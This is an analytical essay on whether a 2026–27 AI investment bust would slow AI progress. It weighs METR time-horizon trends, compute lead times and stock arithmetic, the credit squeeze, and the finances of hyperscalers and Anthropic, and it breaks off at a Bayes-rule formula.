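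If a large part of past progress depended on growing scale, a bust would do more harm than the table suggests. A developer that couldn't train larger models would lose that part at once, however hard its researchers worked. Suppose half of the starting rate of 1.25 depends on growing scale. After three years of frozen compute, methods would be 2.9 times as good as at the start instead of 4.8 times, and the time horizon would have grown by about 60% instead of doubling.

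The true share could be very different from half. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind estimates of algorithmic progress can change those estimates nearly tenfold. Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 2× to 37× a year. Epoch AI also thinks that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Developers could probably keep improving their data with a fixed supply of chips, though they would still have to pay the people who write and check it.

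### Where time horizons stand now

Whitfill and colleagues based their model on a seven-month doubling time, but the trend has since sped up. In January 2026, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, but only about 131 days, a little over four months, since 2023. At that pace, the fall in compute growth from 3× to 1.5× a year would stretch the doubling time to just under 12 months instead of 19. The best systems would then improve almost as fast as they did on average between 2019 and 2023, or perhaps somewhat more slowly.

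 METR's two figures together imply a doubling time of roughly ten months for those earlier years.

The level of the time horizon is harder to measure precisely than its growth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, added in August 2025, a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

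METR published a harder set of tests in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new tasks include some open-ended ones and some that would take people far longer than the old ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

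*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports the trend more than the exact horizons. After allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, it found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best systems probably went from 3 minutes to 30 between mid-2023 and late 2024, extrapolating back from GPT-5 at METR's faster growth rate. Some of the speed-up since 2023 may therefore reflect the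 tasks rather than faster AI progress. Fithian's finding also weakens the case for a constant ε, which requires each tenfold increase in the horizon to take the same increase in effective compute.

AI looks less capable in work inside AI companies than it does on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

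### AI systems as researchers

The model's most contestable assumption is that only compute limits the search for better methods. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without needing more hardware. If AI can do much of the research, a developer might use the extra research labour to make up for a shortage of chips.

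They tried adding human researchers to the second equation, with labour counting for about two-thirds of the research input and compute for one-third. If staff kept growing by 1.6× a year, halving compute growth would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. With compute tripling every year, the same figures give about 41%. Including human labour therefore changes the result little, and in a bust it might not change it at all, since developers short of money would also stop hiring.

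AI labour could grow much faster than that. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it.

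The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on the main measure, a score combining many benchmarks, was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

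If METR is roughly right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from training compute as well as better methods, so doubling the overall pace would require methods to improve about two to three times as fast as before. Better methods in turn depend on both labour and experimental compute. If these matter equally, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra's final estimate is about ten times as much, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

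Anthropic employees informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, which fits. But in July METR (2026) had guessed that a 3.5-fold gain for researchers would be enough to double overall progress. The gap between 3.5 and 10 shows how little anyone knows about the trade-off between labour and compute, which would matter most in a bust.

Karthik Tadepalli doubts that AI deserves 80% of the credit. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that when a company's researchers suddenly have more ideas to test, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute.

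METR had ruled out training compute as the cause, but labs also use chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress in software is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. If Anthropic increased both by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain. AI's share of the whole speed-up would then fall from 80% to 44%, and the extra compute would account for 36%.

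That split assumes Anthropic matched a tenfold gain in labour with ten times the experimental compute, on top of its normal growth. That seems like a lot to obtain in a year. If the extra increase was only threefold, AI accounts for about 58% of the acceleration under the same formula. In either case, a sizeable part of the acceleration came from compute that a company in a bust might not be able to afford. AI researchers also run on chips, so they compete with the experiments for the same machines.

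In the labour version of Whitfill's model, AI research labour could largely make up for a freeze in compute. If research compute stopped growing entirely while AI multiplied the effective amount of research labour by ten every year, the time horizon would still grow at about 84% of its earlier rate, once growth rates had settled. The earlier rate is the one it had when compute tripled each year and staff grew by 1.6×.

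Tenfold growth every year is a very strong assumption, and in the formula, labour can also replace experiments without limit. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, extra coding labour can raise research effort at most 15-fold, because researchers eventually can only wait for experiments to finish. METR's finding that models still design poor evaluations suggests another limit, since a developer with few chips needs good judgement about which experiments to run.

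In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) emphasizes METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also made its observations at a company whose compute was growing quickly. Researchers there had little chance to learn how much AI could do for them with a fixed supply of chips, and a bust would probably be the first real test of this.

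## The view that AI would keep advancing through a bust

A fall in spending wouldn't stop the growth of computing power, at least at first, though a long halt in that growth would slow AI badly. People who expect AI to keep advancing through a bust give three reasons. Chips and data centres that companies have already ordered would keep arriving. If financially weak buyers failed, others could rent or buy computing power more cheaply. The richest companies could keep paying for new capacity out of their own income. Some people who hold this view conclude that even a severe crash would only modestly delay dangerously capable AI.

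But lenders could cut back more than AI's prospects justify. An investor who still believes in the technology may stop lending because other investors would think it irresponsible to continue.

### Lead times

The *lead time* is the delay between deciding to build computing capacity and using it. Edelman and Ho, at Epoch AI, estimated how the lead time grows as a developer invests more in compute. It grows because larger investments require kinds of construction that take longer.

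| What the developer has to wait for | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

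The estimates are rough. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site will probably take four or five years. On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to build time.

Edelman and Ho explained why growth in compute would slow even without a bust. Investors prefer to see what one round of building earns before they pay for the next, and they have to wait longer each time. OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 if its compute kept growing by 2.2× a year, but only in about 2035 with longer lead times.

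Early in a bust, though, the same delays would protect AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd made this point to a reader of his post on a possible crash in AI shares, who had argued that AI depends unusually heavily on investment. A bust would have done less harm to the iPhone, because Apple held over $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it.

Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in spending on compute would slow AI a lot. But he thought past investment had "baked in" much of the coming growth. If companies cut capital expenditure now, the effects might not appear for a couple of years, and by then further advances might have brought investors back. His argument persuaded the reader that lower investment and slower progress were less likely to reinforce each other.

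The argument assumes that better AI attracts money. In autumn 2026, some lenders pulled back even though AI systems were improving quickly, because they doubted that the revenue would cover the debt.

A couple of years also seems too long for the chips. Most of Google's spending on technical infrastructure goes on equipment, not buildings, and chips have a lead time of only about half a year. A company in trouble could finish a building and leave half of it empty, so it would be adding less capacity within a year or so. Growth in buildings and power lines is therefore harder to stop than growth in computing equipment.

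How quickly companies could cut spending depends largely on their contracts. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve counted the obligations of seven large technology companies in November. They had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had yet to start, and had more than $2 trillion in guarantees and in take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it takes the goods. These obligations make it more likely that capacity will arrive, but they run for many years, so we can't tell from the totals how much will arrive in 2027 or 2028.

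Lead times also delay the recovery. Suppose spending falls in early 2027, a chip maker cancels a factory that would have opened in 2031, and investment recovers in early 2029. Data-centre owners can then fill their half-empty buildings within months, as long as existing factories make enough chips. But a factory begun in 2029 won't open until 2033 or 2034. If demand has returned to its old path, chips will be in short supply from 2031, two years after investment recovered.

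### The arithmetic of the compute stock

Suppose that the computing power added each year has been growing 2.5-fold. This would follow from the 70% annual growth in hyperscalers' capital expenditure if each dollar bought nearly 50% more computing power every year. Counting the latest year's additions as 1, the whole stock is

1 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67

The latest year's additions therefore make up 60% of the stock. If the trend continues, next year's additions will be 2.5 times as large, and the stock will grow by 150%. It will grow by 60% if additions stay flat and by 30% if they halve.

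The logarithmic growth rates are 0.92 on trend, 0.47 with flat additions and 0.26 with halved ones. Growth continues, but at about half the old rate in the flat case and under a third in the halved case. If the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, halved additions would lengthen its doubling time from about four months to about 15.

The longer additions stay low, the further the stock of chips falls behind. This table sets the present stock at 1 and does not subtract chips that wear out.

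| Years from now | Additions keep growing 2.5× | Additions stay flat | Additions halve and stay there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Halving spending slows growth in the stock of computing power less than halving additions to it, provided that chips keep getting better value. If spending halves but a dollar still buys nearly 50% more computing power than it did a year earlier, the stock grows by about 44% in the first year. If spending stays flat instead, the stock grows by about 88%.

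A short bust would delay additions by longer than the bust itself lasted. If additions halved for one year and then grew 2.5-fold a year again, they would run about 21 months behind the old trend, unless companies made up some of the shortfall. The halving would return additions to their level of about nine months earlier, and they would also miss a year of growth. If the halving lasted three years, the lag would be almost four.

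A more optimistic guess, posted under *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* on the forum LessWrong, is that a bust might cut the compute of models in 2031 by up to a factor of three, from a projected 200 to 400 times that of models now in use. Even a threefold cut would leave models with roughly 70 to 130 times today's compute. It would erase only about 14 months of progress at 2.5-fold annual growth, or about a fifth of the expected growth in logarithmic terms. The delay would be this modest only if the bust was short or companies caught up afterwards.

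Chips also wear out, or become so outdated that they are no longer worth the electricity they use. If they last six years, as Google expects its servers to, retirements would barely shrink the stock early in a bust, because it has grown so fast that only about 1% of it is more than five years old.

If additions stayed at half their old level, the stock of chips would roughly double over five years, then shrink in the sixth as the chips from the last boom year all reached the end of their lives at about the same time. If chips lasted only three years, the stock would peak after two years and fall slightly below its starting level in the third. But owners would probably run old chips for longer in a bust, since fewer new ones would need the same power and floor space.

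### Would compute get cheaper?

Once a company has built a data centre, the only costs it can avoid by switching the machines off are electricity, staff and repairs. Suppose a chip and its share of the building cost $2 an hour when spread over the chip's lifetime, and running it costs another $0.50. The owner needs $2.50 an hour to break even, but if demand collapses, renting the chip out for $0.60 is still better than leaving it idle.

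If the owner goes bankrupt and someone buys the data centre for a quarter of what it cost, the new owner breaks even at $1. The chips do as much work as before, and the old shareholders and lenders bear the loss.

Many of the weaker data-centre owners may well fail. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) reports that the research firm Gartner predicts more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. Gartner also expects AI providers to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and to earn at most $3.6 trillion in related revenue. *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) reports Gartner's estimate that data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion over that period to cover their spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. Even if these forecasts are much too gloomy, a lot of equipment could be sold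 cheaply.

In late 2026, however, compute was expensive. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company told investors this cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Because developers were paying extra for spare machines, they would probably start using a bankrupt neocloud's chips quickly, but its bankruptcy wouldn't make compute cheap.

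Whether chip rents rise or fall in a bust depends on its cause. If customers stop paying for AI, chips stand idle and rents fall. If lenders stop financing data centres while customers keep coming, fewer chips arrive and rents rise. The credit squeeze of 2026 looked more like a shortage of lending than of customers. The link between rents and demand is a problem for the optimistic view, because developers are unlikely to have cheap compute and strong income at the same time. The fall in demand that made compute cheap would also cut the income they use to pay for it.

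Cheap compute might also do little for the leading developers, which have agreed to prices years in advance. Anthropic has about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. About $213.8 billion of that is in deals that are still conditional or can be terminated, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). If rents halved, Anthropic would still owe the old price on most of the rest, while a small competitor could rent the same chips for half as much. That would help new companies with new ideas more than it would help improve the best existing systems, at least until one of the new companies caught up.

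### The credit squeeze of 2026

AI-related debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, and Mills lists several other signs of strain from October. Yields on CoreWeave's debt rose above 15%, and its shares fell 15.5% before recovering. About $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle data-centre campus became stressed. Firmus, a cloud company that Nvidia backs, shelved a share sale that would have valued it at more than $30 billion. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, confirmed that his bank was tightening credit.

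A funding squeeze can affect future capacity much more than existing capacity, as CoreWeave's debts show. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that about 96% of CoreWeave's debt carries interest of around 7%, because most of its customers have top credit ratings. Investors wanted 15–16% to buy its plain bonds, which finance the next group of data centres. Borrowing a billion dollars at 15% instead of 7% costs an extra $80 million a year. CoreWeave can keep running what it has already built, but many new projects that would make money at 7% would lose money at 15%.

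CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told employees that its backlog of deals was more than enough to support its debts. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, said that CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling. Both had an interest in saying so, since Intrator runs CoreWeave and Nvidia owns shares in it. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, also doubted that an AI bust was imminent. Ma reports that he told CNBC investors had seized on one warning sign after another for three years, but the market had kept reaching new highs. Still, he didn't expect every company in the industry to be able to keep financing itself as interest rates rose.

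Part of the squeeze on borrowing came from outside AI. The Iran war and high oil prices had pushed bond yields to their highest level in more than 20 years, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. Borrowing could therefore become easier without lenders thinking better of AI, or harder even if AI companies performed well.

Lending recovered quickly after September. By 29 November, borrowers had issued $80 billion of AI-related debt that month, more than in any other month of 2026 except June, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). That brought the year's total to $599 billion, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025.

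But credit investors increasingly wanted faster repayment, stronger leases and completed projects, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). Matt Brill manages bonds at Invesco, whose funds may hold debt from the companies he discusses. If lenders prefer finished data centres, owners of existing capacity can refinance while developers of new projects struggle to borrow, and the effect on AI shows up only a few years later.

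Investors may also be willing to hold only so much AI debt, however safe it looks. The Federal Reserve found that advanced computing's share of investment-grade borrowing by companies outside finance grew from less than 6% in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. A pension fund that wants to spread its risks can't let one industry's share of its bonds grow like that for long.

The Federal Reserve puts debt issuance at more than $680 billion by October, compared with the $599 billion estimate. The totals aren't directly comparable because the Federal Reserve's includes some kinds of private debt and leaves out others, as EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains. By either count, the AI industry borrowed far more in 2026 than in any earlier year, despite the squeeze.

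### Could the hyperscalers pay for it themselves?

Every major hyperscaler except Microsoft issued debt in 2026. Amazon issued about $99 billion, Alphabet about $80 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each. These figures include debt in foreign currencies but not money the companies raised through separate legal entities.

Brill finds hyperscalers' balance sheets less worrying than the headlines suggest. Their debts have grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA) have grown by $323 billion. This comparison makes their finances look better than they are, because EBITDA leaves out the cost of equipment wearing out, which is very large for a company that has to replace most of its chips every six years or so.

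His cash forecast is more useful here. He expects hyperscalers' free cash flow to bottom out at about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. Analysts expect capital expenditure of $1.04 trillion in 2027, so his forecast implies that the companies' operations would bring in roughly $840 billion in cash that year.

Without new borrowing, they could still spend more than the $730 billion or so they forecast for 2026. The calculation is rough, since the two forecasts may not cover the same companies, and it leaves nothing for dividends or repaying old debts.

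Other estimates attribute more of the spending to credit. Mills writes that a third of AI capital expenditure already comes from debt, although the Goldman Sachs figure she links to is a forecast for 2027. If the hyperscalers lost a third of $1.04 trillion, they would spend about $690 billion, a little less than in 2026. On both estimates, a complete loss of credit would leave their spending roughly flat. Growth in the compute stock would slow, but it could still be something like 88% in a year.

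Hyperscalers' spending would halve only if their managers decided to cut it or the rest of their business shrank. Todd originally thought a share crash might leave investment largely intact because hyperscalers' revenues don't depend much on the economic cycle. He has since noted that debt now pays for much more of the compute and capital expenditure has grown a lot relative to revenue. The calculation also assumes that the companies' AI income holds up. If customers stopped paying for AI, the $840 billion would be too high.

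The hyperscalers have also tied themselves to weaker companies. A data-centre developer with poor credit can borrow to build because a hyperscaler has promised to lease the finished site. Chip designers guarantee what used chips will be worth so that lenders will accept them as collateral. If a designer guarantees that a chip will be worth $10,000 at the end of a loan, and a glut pushes the market price down to $4,000, the designer has to cover the $6,000 difference. A glut would therefore make compute cheaper for AI developers but cost some of the industry's strongest companies a lot of money.

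The Federal Reserve warned that large technology companies might absorb losses from weaker ones in this way, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Lichtenberg reports that Michael Barr, a Fed governor, put the maximum value of these off-balance-sheet obligations at more than $3 trillion and said their opacity could make a sell-off worse. Only part of that would come due even in a severe bust, but nobody outside the companies seems to know how much, so the hyperscalers' finances are less reassuring than their cash flow suggests.

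### Could AI developers survive?

Software companies can often survive a downturn by laying off staff and living on subscriptions from existing customers. AI start-ups have a harder time surviving one because they spend mostly on chips, and if they stop paying for those, they have nothing to sell.

Anthropic is better placed than most start-ups. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It blamed the loss mainly on short-term compute and on $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding the donation charges and pay in shares, its profit margin was 15%.

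Anthropic's net losses are a poor guide to whether it will run out of money. Most of the $23.3 billion it lost in the third quarter was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that convert into its shares had become more valuable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, makes the same point about the $80 billion loss in the first half of the year. By his count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

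Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, the company planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56–63 billion before costs.

These reserves are very large, but the bills are larger. Anthropic expects to pay about $69.8 billion of its commitments in the year starting in October 2026, which is almost exactly what it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace before paying salaries.

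AdValorem also reports that nearly half of the $895.4 billion is due before the end of 2030, which works out to roughly $115 billion a year after the first year. If revenue stopped growing, covering the gap between that and current income would use up Anthropic's reserves in about three years, or sooner counting its other costs. Terminating some contracts would help but leave the company with less compute.

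Anthropic could probably get through a year or two without new money from investors if its customers stayed. Customers matter more to its survival than lenders do. A developer with smaller reserves could fail much sooner. Its staff and ideas could move to a stronger company, but some of its work would be lost and its rented chips would be idle for a while.

### Governments, Chinese developers and open-weight models

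If private money ran out, a government could pay for compute directly, but it would have to spend far more than governments have spent on AI so far. The US government's AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024 total less than a third of what Anthropic alone expects to pay on its commitments in a year. Chinese state funds have invested much more, but their total from 2000 to 2023 is only about a quarter of what the four largest American spenders forecast for 2026.

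A financial crisis would give the US government a reason to act. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, private-credit vehicles and utilities. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said in November that Fed staff had begun modelling scenarios that include an AI disappointment, Lichtenberg reports.

But a rescue of the banks would mainly keep existing data centres open and wouldn't pay for new chips. A government would be more likely to pay for them if it saw AI as a military race that it must not lose. Even then, new sites would have the usual lead times, so a programme that started a year into the bust might add little for another year or two.

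Chinese developers rely less on American lenders, so a squeeze in American credit would affect them mostly indirectly. They could keep improving their systems while American companies cut back, but this would advance the world's best AI only once they had overtaken the leaders. Chinese competition therefore offers some protection against a stall of many years, but much less against a slowdown of one or two. It might also push the US government to step in sooner.

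Open-weight models are AI systems whose developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run them. If a developer went bankrupt, people could keep using its open-weight models as long as they had chips to run them on. Researchers could also keep modifying them cheaply.

But open-weight models can take income from the companies that fund the development of the most advanced systems. Mills reports that businesses quick to adopt AI are turning to open-weight models to cut costs. In a recession, more businesses would presumably do the same. Open-weight models make it very unlikely that a bust would erase AI abilities, but they may make it harder for developers to finance the next advance.

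### Research or paying customers

A developer's research compute might fall in a bust even if its total compute kept growing. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses half for research and half for serving customers. In a bust, its total grows by 30%, to 130 units. If serving customers takes twice as much compute as before, 30 units are left for research, a fall of 40%. If it takes the same amount as before, research gets 80 units, an increase of 60%.

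Demand for AI was growing very fast in late 2026. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in one quarter even though lower prices and discounts reduced it by about $600 million, so customers' use must have grown even faster. More efficient models offset some of this growth by serving the same customers with fewer chips. But if lenders withdrew while demand kept growing at that rate, research would have to compete with paying customers for scarce chips.

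A developer short of cash has good reason to put serving customers ahead of research, because customers pay this month, while an experiment may take a year to earn anything, or never do so. Training runs are also easier to postpone than data-centre leases are to cancel. If customer demand fell, more chips would be free for research, but the developer would have less income to pay for them.

Competition would discourage AI companies from cutting research, because a company that stopped improving its models would soon lose customers to one that hadn't. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve itself, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if that fails. If its managers believe that, they will protect research for as long as they can and accept slower growth in sales. Epoch AI also thought developers could keep training compute growing for a year or two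 after growth in total compute had slowed, by giving training a larger share.

They can do this only for a while, because the share can't exceed 100% and they still need revenue from customers. Google would probably face less pressure to choose than Anthropic, because Google owns many of its chips and earns most of its money from other products.

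## The view that a technical stall would come first and cause the bust

A bust could also result from slower progress instead of causing it. On this view, investors are paying mainly for AI systems that don't exist yet. If new models stop being much better than old ones, investors will give up on the income they were hoping for and stop funding data centres. Erich Grunewald's 2023 forecast relied on the same link, since he thought a winter would most likely begin when AI stopped becoming more useful.

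If this view is right, it hardly matters whether developers could keep improving their systems through a bust, because progress would already have stopped.

### How a stall would lead to a bust

A data centre begun in 2026 will earn most of its income from models that nobody has trained yet. Share prices depend on distant income too. A standard formula values a company at

*P* = *D*/(*r* − *g*)

where *D* is the cash it will pay its owners next year, *r* is the yearly return that investors demand, and *g* is the rate at which they expect the payments to grow. A company that will pay out $10 billion next year is worth $250 billion if investors demand 10% and expect growth of 6%. If they expect growth of only 2%, it is worth $125 billion. News that AI had stopped improving could therefore halve a company's value before it lost a single customer.

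A stall would also help competitors catch up. The developer with the best model can charge much more than the model costs to run. If its next model is no better, others will match it within a year or two, and competition will push the price down.

But a stall would also save developers a lot of money. Gary Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop. Suppose such a family of models brings in $1 billion a month more than it costs to run. If a better model replaces it after six months, the developer has lost $4 billion. If it stays on sale for 18 months at the same price, the developer has made $8 billion. A mild slowdown could therefore help AI developers but badly hurt Nvidia, which needs them to keep ordering more chips.

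### The plateau claims of 2025

In late 2025, several critics thought progress was already faltering. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle interviewed some of them for *AI bubble about to pop as returns on investment fall short?* (2025). Marcus guessed that the industry would fall apart, possibly soon, because "the fundamentals, technical and economic, make no sense." Julien Garran, a partner at the research firm MacroStrategy Partnership, said AI platforms had "already hit the wall".

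According to DW, Garran blamed the economics of AI rather than technical limits. The cost of training new models was soaring, and he thought the improvements were small. He estimated that investors had misallocated capital worth 65% of US GDP, 17 times as much as in the dot-com boom.

The British foreign-policy institute Chatham House made the argument more clearly a month later, in *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025). The article described large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as "hitting a performance plateau", with smaller gains despite higher training costs. If the plateau continued, it would contradict the premise of much of the investment, that AI would keep improving exponentially.

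AI did not plateau in 2025. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours that August, and nine months later it was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure the longest horizons. People who expected a bust because they thought AI had stopped improving were wrong about the stall, even if a bust follows.

A shortage of hardware may explain part of the apparent plateau. Developers had released few models much larger than GPT-4 because the chips then in use couldn't run very large models cheaply for millions of customers. If that was the reason, the apparent technical limit was partly a limit on spending, since buying better chips would ease it.

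Garran's claim about costs is harder to judge, because a model can be far better than the last one and still earn less than it cost. Marcus took a similar position in November 2026, accepting that AI might be improving but doubting that it would improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested. He also admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

By then, Marcus thought the bubble had popped (*Game over, man?*, 2026). His reasons were that Nvidia was unlikely to keep financing its own customers, that developers had no technical advantage competitors couldn't copy, and that the midterm elections had ended the industry's favourable treatment in Washington. None of these requires AI to have stalled. The argument about competition, which Marcus has made since 2023, has held up best. His complaint that the systems are unreliable also has some support, since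 METR found models weaker at judgement than at coding.

### What else could cause a bust

Investment could fall for at least five reasons, and only disappointing capability implies a stall. The others would probably look different from the start.

| Cause | What people would probably see first |
|---|---|
| Disappointing capability | New models do little better than old ones, both on tests and at work |
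| Overbuilding | Chips stand idle and rents fall |
| Price competition | Customers use AI much more, but developers' profits don't grow |
| Slow adoption | Models do well on tests, but few businesses pay for them |
| Dearer credit | Weaker borrowers cancel projects while existing chips stay busy |

Slow adoption looked like a serious threat in 2025. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, told DW that the bubble could burst unless lasting new uses appeared quickly. A US Census Bureau survey had found that the share of large firms using AI tools fell from nearly 14% in June to under 12% in August. A year after Frey spoke of falling use, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was about 12 times as high. Some of that revenue may have come from its competitors' customers, but businesses were clearly paying for AI.

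Overbuilding doesn't fit the autumn of 2026 very well either. Anthropic was paying extra for compute at short notice, which it would have had no reason to do if chips were standing idle. The industry may still have ordered too much for 2028.

Higher interest rates are a better explanation. In the valuation formula, raising *r* from 10% to 14% halves the company's value, as does cutting *g* from 6% to 2%. Someone who sees only the share price can't tell whether investors have lost faith in AI or can earn more elsewhere. In October 2026 the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose above 5.3%, its highest level since 2002, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026).

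The pattern of losses also suggests that credit was the cause. The economist Dean Baker (2026) reports in *The AI Bubble* that by 23 November, Oracle's shares had fallen 48.1% since the start of the year and CoreWeave's 44.8%. Both companies depend heavily on borrowing, and Oracle lacks the huge profits from other businesses that the larger hyperscalers can spend on data centres. This evidence isn't conclusive, because investors who had lost faith in AI would probably also sell the most indebted companies first.

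Anthropic's flotation is a better test, since the company's value depends almost entirely on how good its AI is. It sold shares at $83 during the sell-off, above its planned range of $70–78. The shares rose sharply on the first day but fell below $83 within a week, according to *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Investors were nervous about Anthropic but still willing to buy its shares.

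Politics and physical shortages could cut spending too. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports that Ed Yardeni, a market strategist, lists both alongside finance as constraints on the boom. Data centres were running short of electricity, and several candidates who opposed new data centres won in the midterms. A local government can stop a project by refusing a building permit, even if lenders are willing to fund it and the AI keeps improving. Yardeni thinks these constraints could make the boom last longer by preventing companies from building too much.

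AI progress can disappoint investors without stalling. If investors have priced in a time horizon that doubles every four months and it starts doubling every seven, many revenue forecasts will fail and shares could crash. Yet AI would still be improving about as fast as it did on average between 2019 and 2025, a pace that would have counted as very fast a few years earlier.

### A bust as a cause and as evidence

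In an online discussion in October 2025, someone asked whether a popped AI bubble should change people's minds about near-term artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. The questioner thought that language models had fundamental weaknesses and that each tenfold increase in compute was bringing less practical benefit. On that view, investors and people who expected AGI soon were making the same mistake, so a bust should make AGI look further away.

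Another participant replied that a collapse in investment could matter to a forecast of AGI in two ways. It could delay AGI by cutting research funding, even if developers were on the right track, and it might mean that investors had learned something discouraging. But a bubble could also pop because of trouble in Taiwan, an export ban on rare earths or one struggling company's decision to give up. The participant would therefore change the forecast only slightly in response to a market signal, and would put more trust in direct information about what the models can do.

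Bayes' rule shows how much a bust should count as evidence:

odds of a stall after the bust = odds before × P(bust | stall)/P(bust | no stall)

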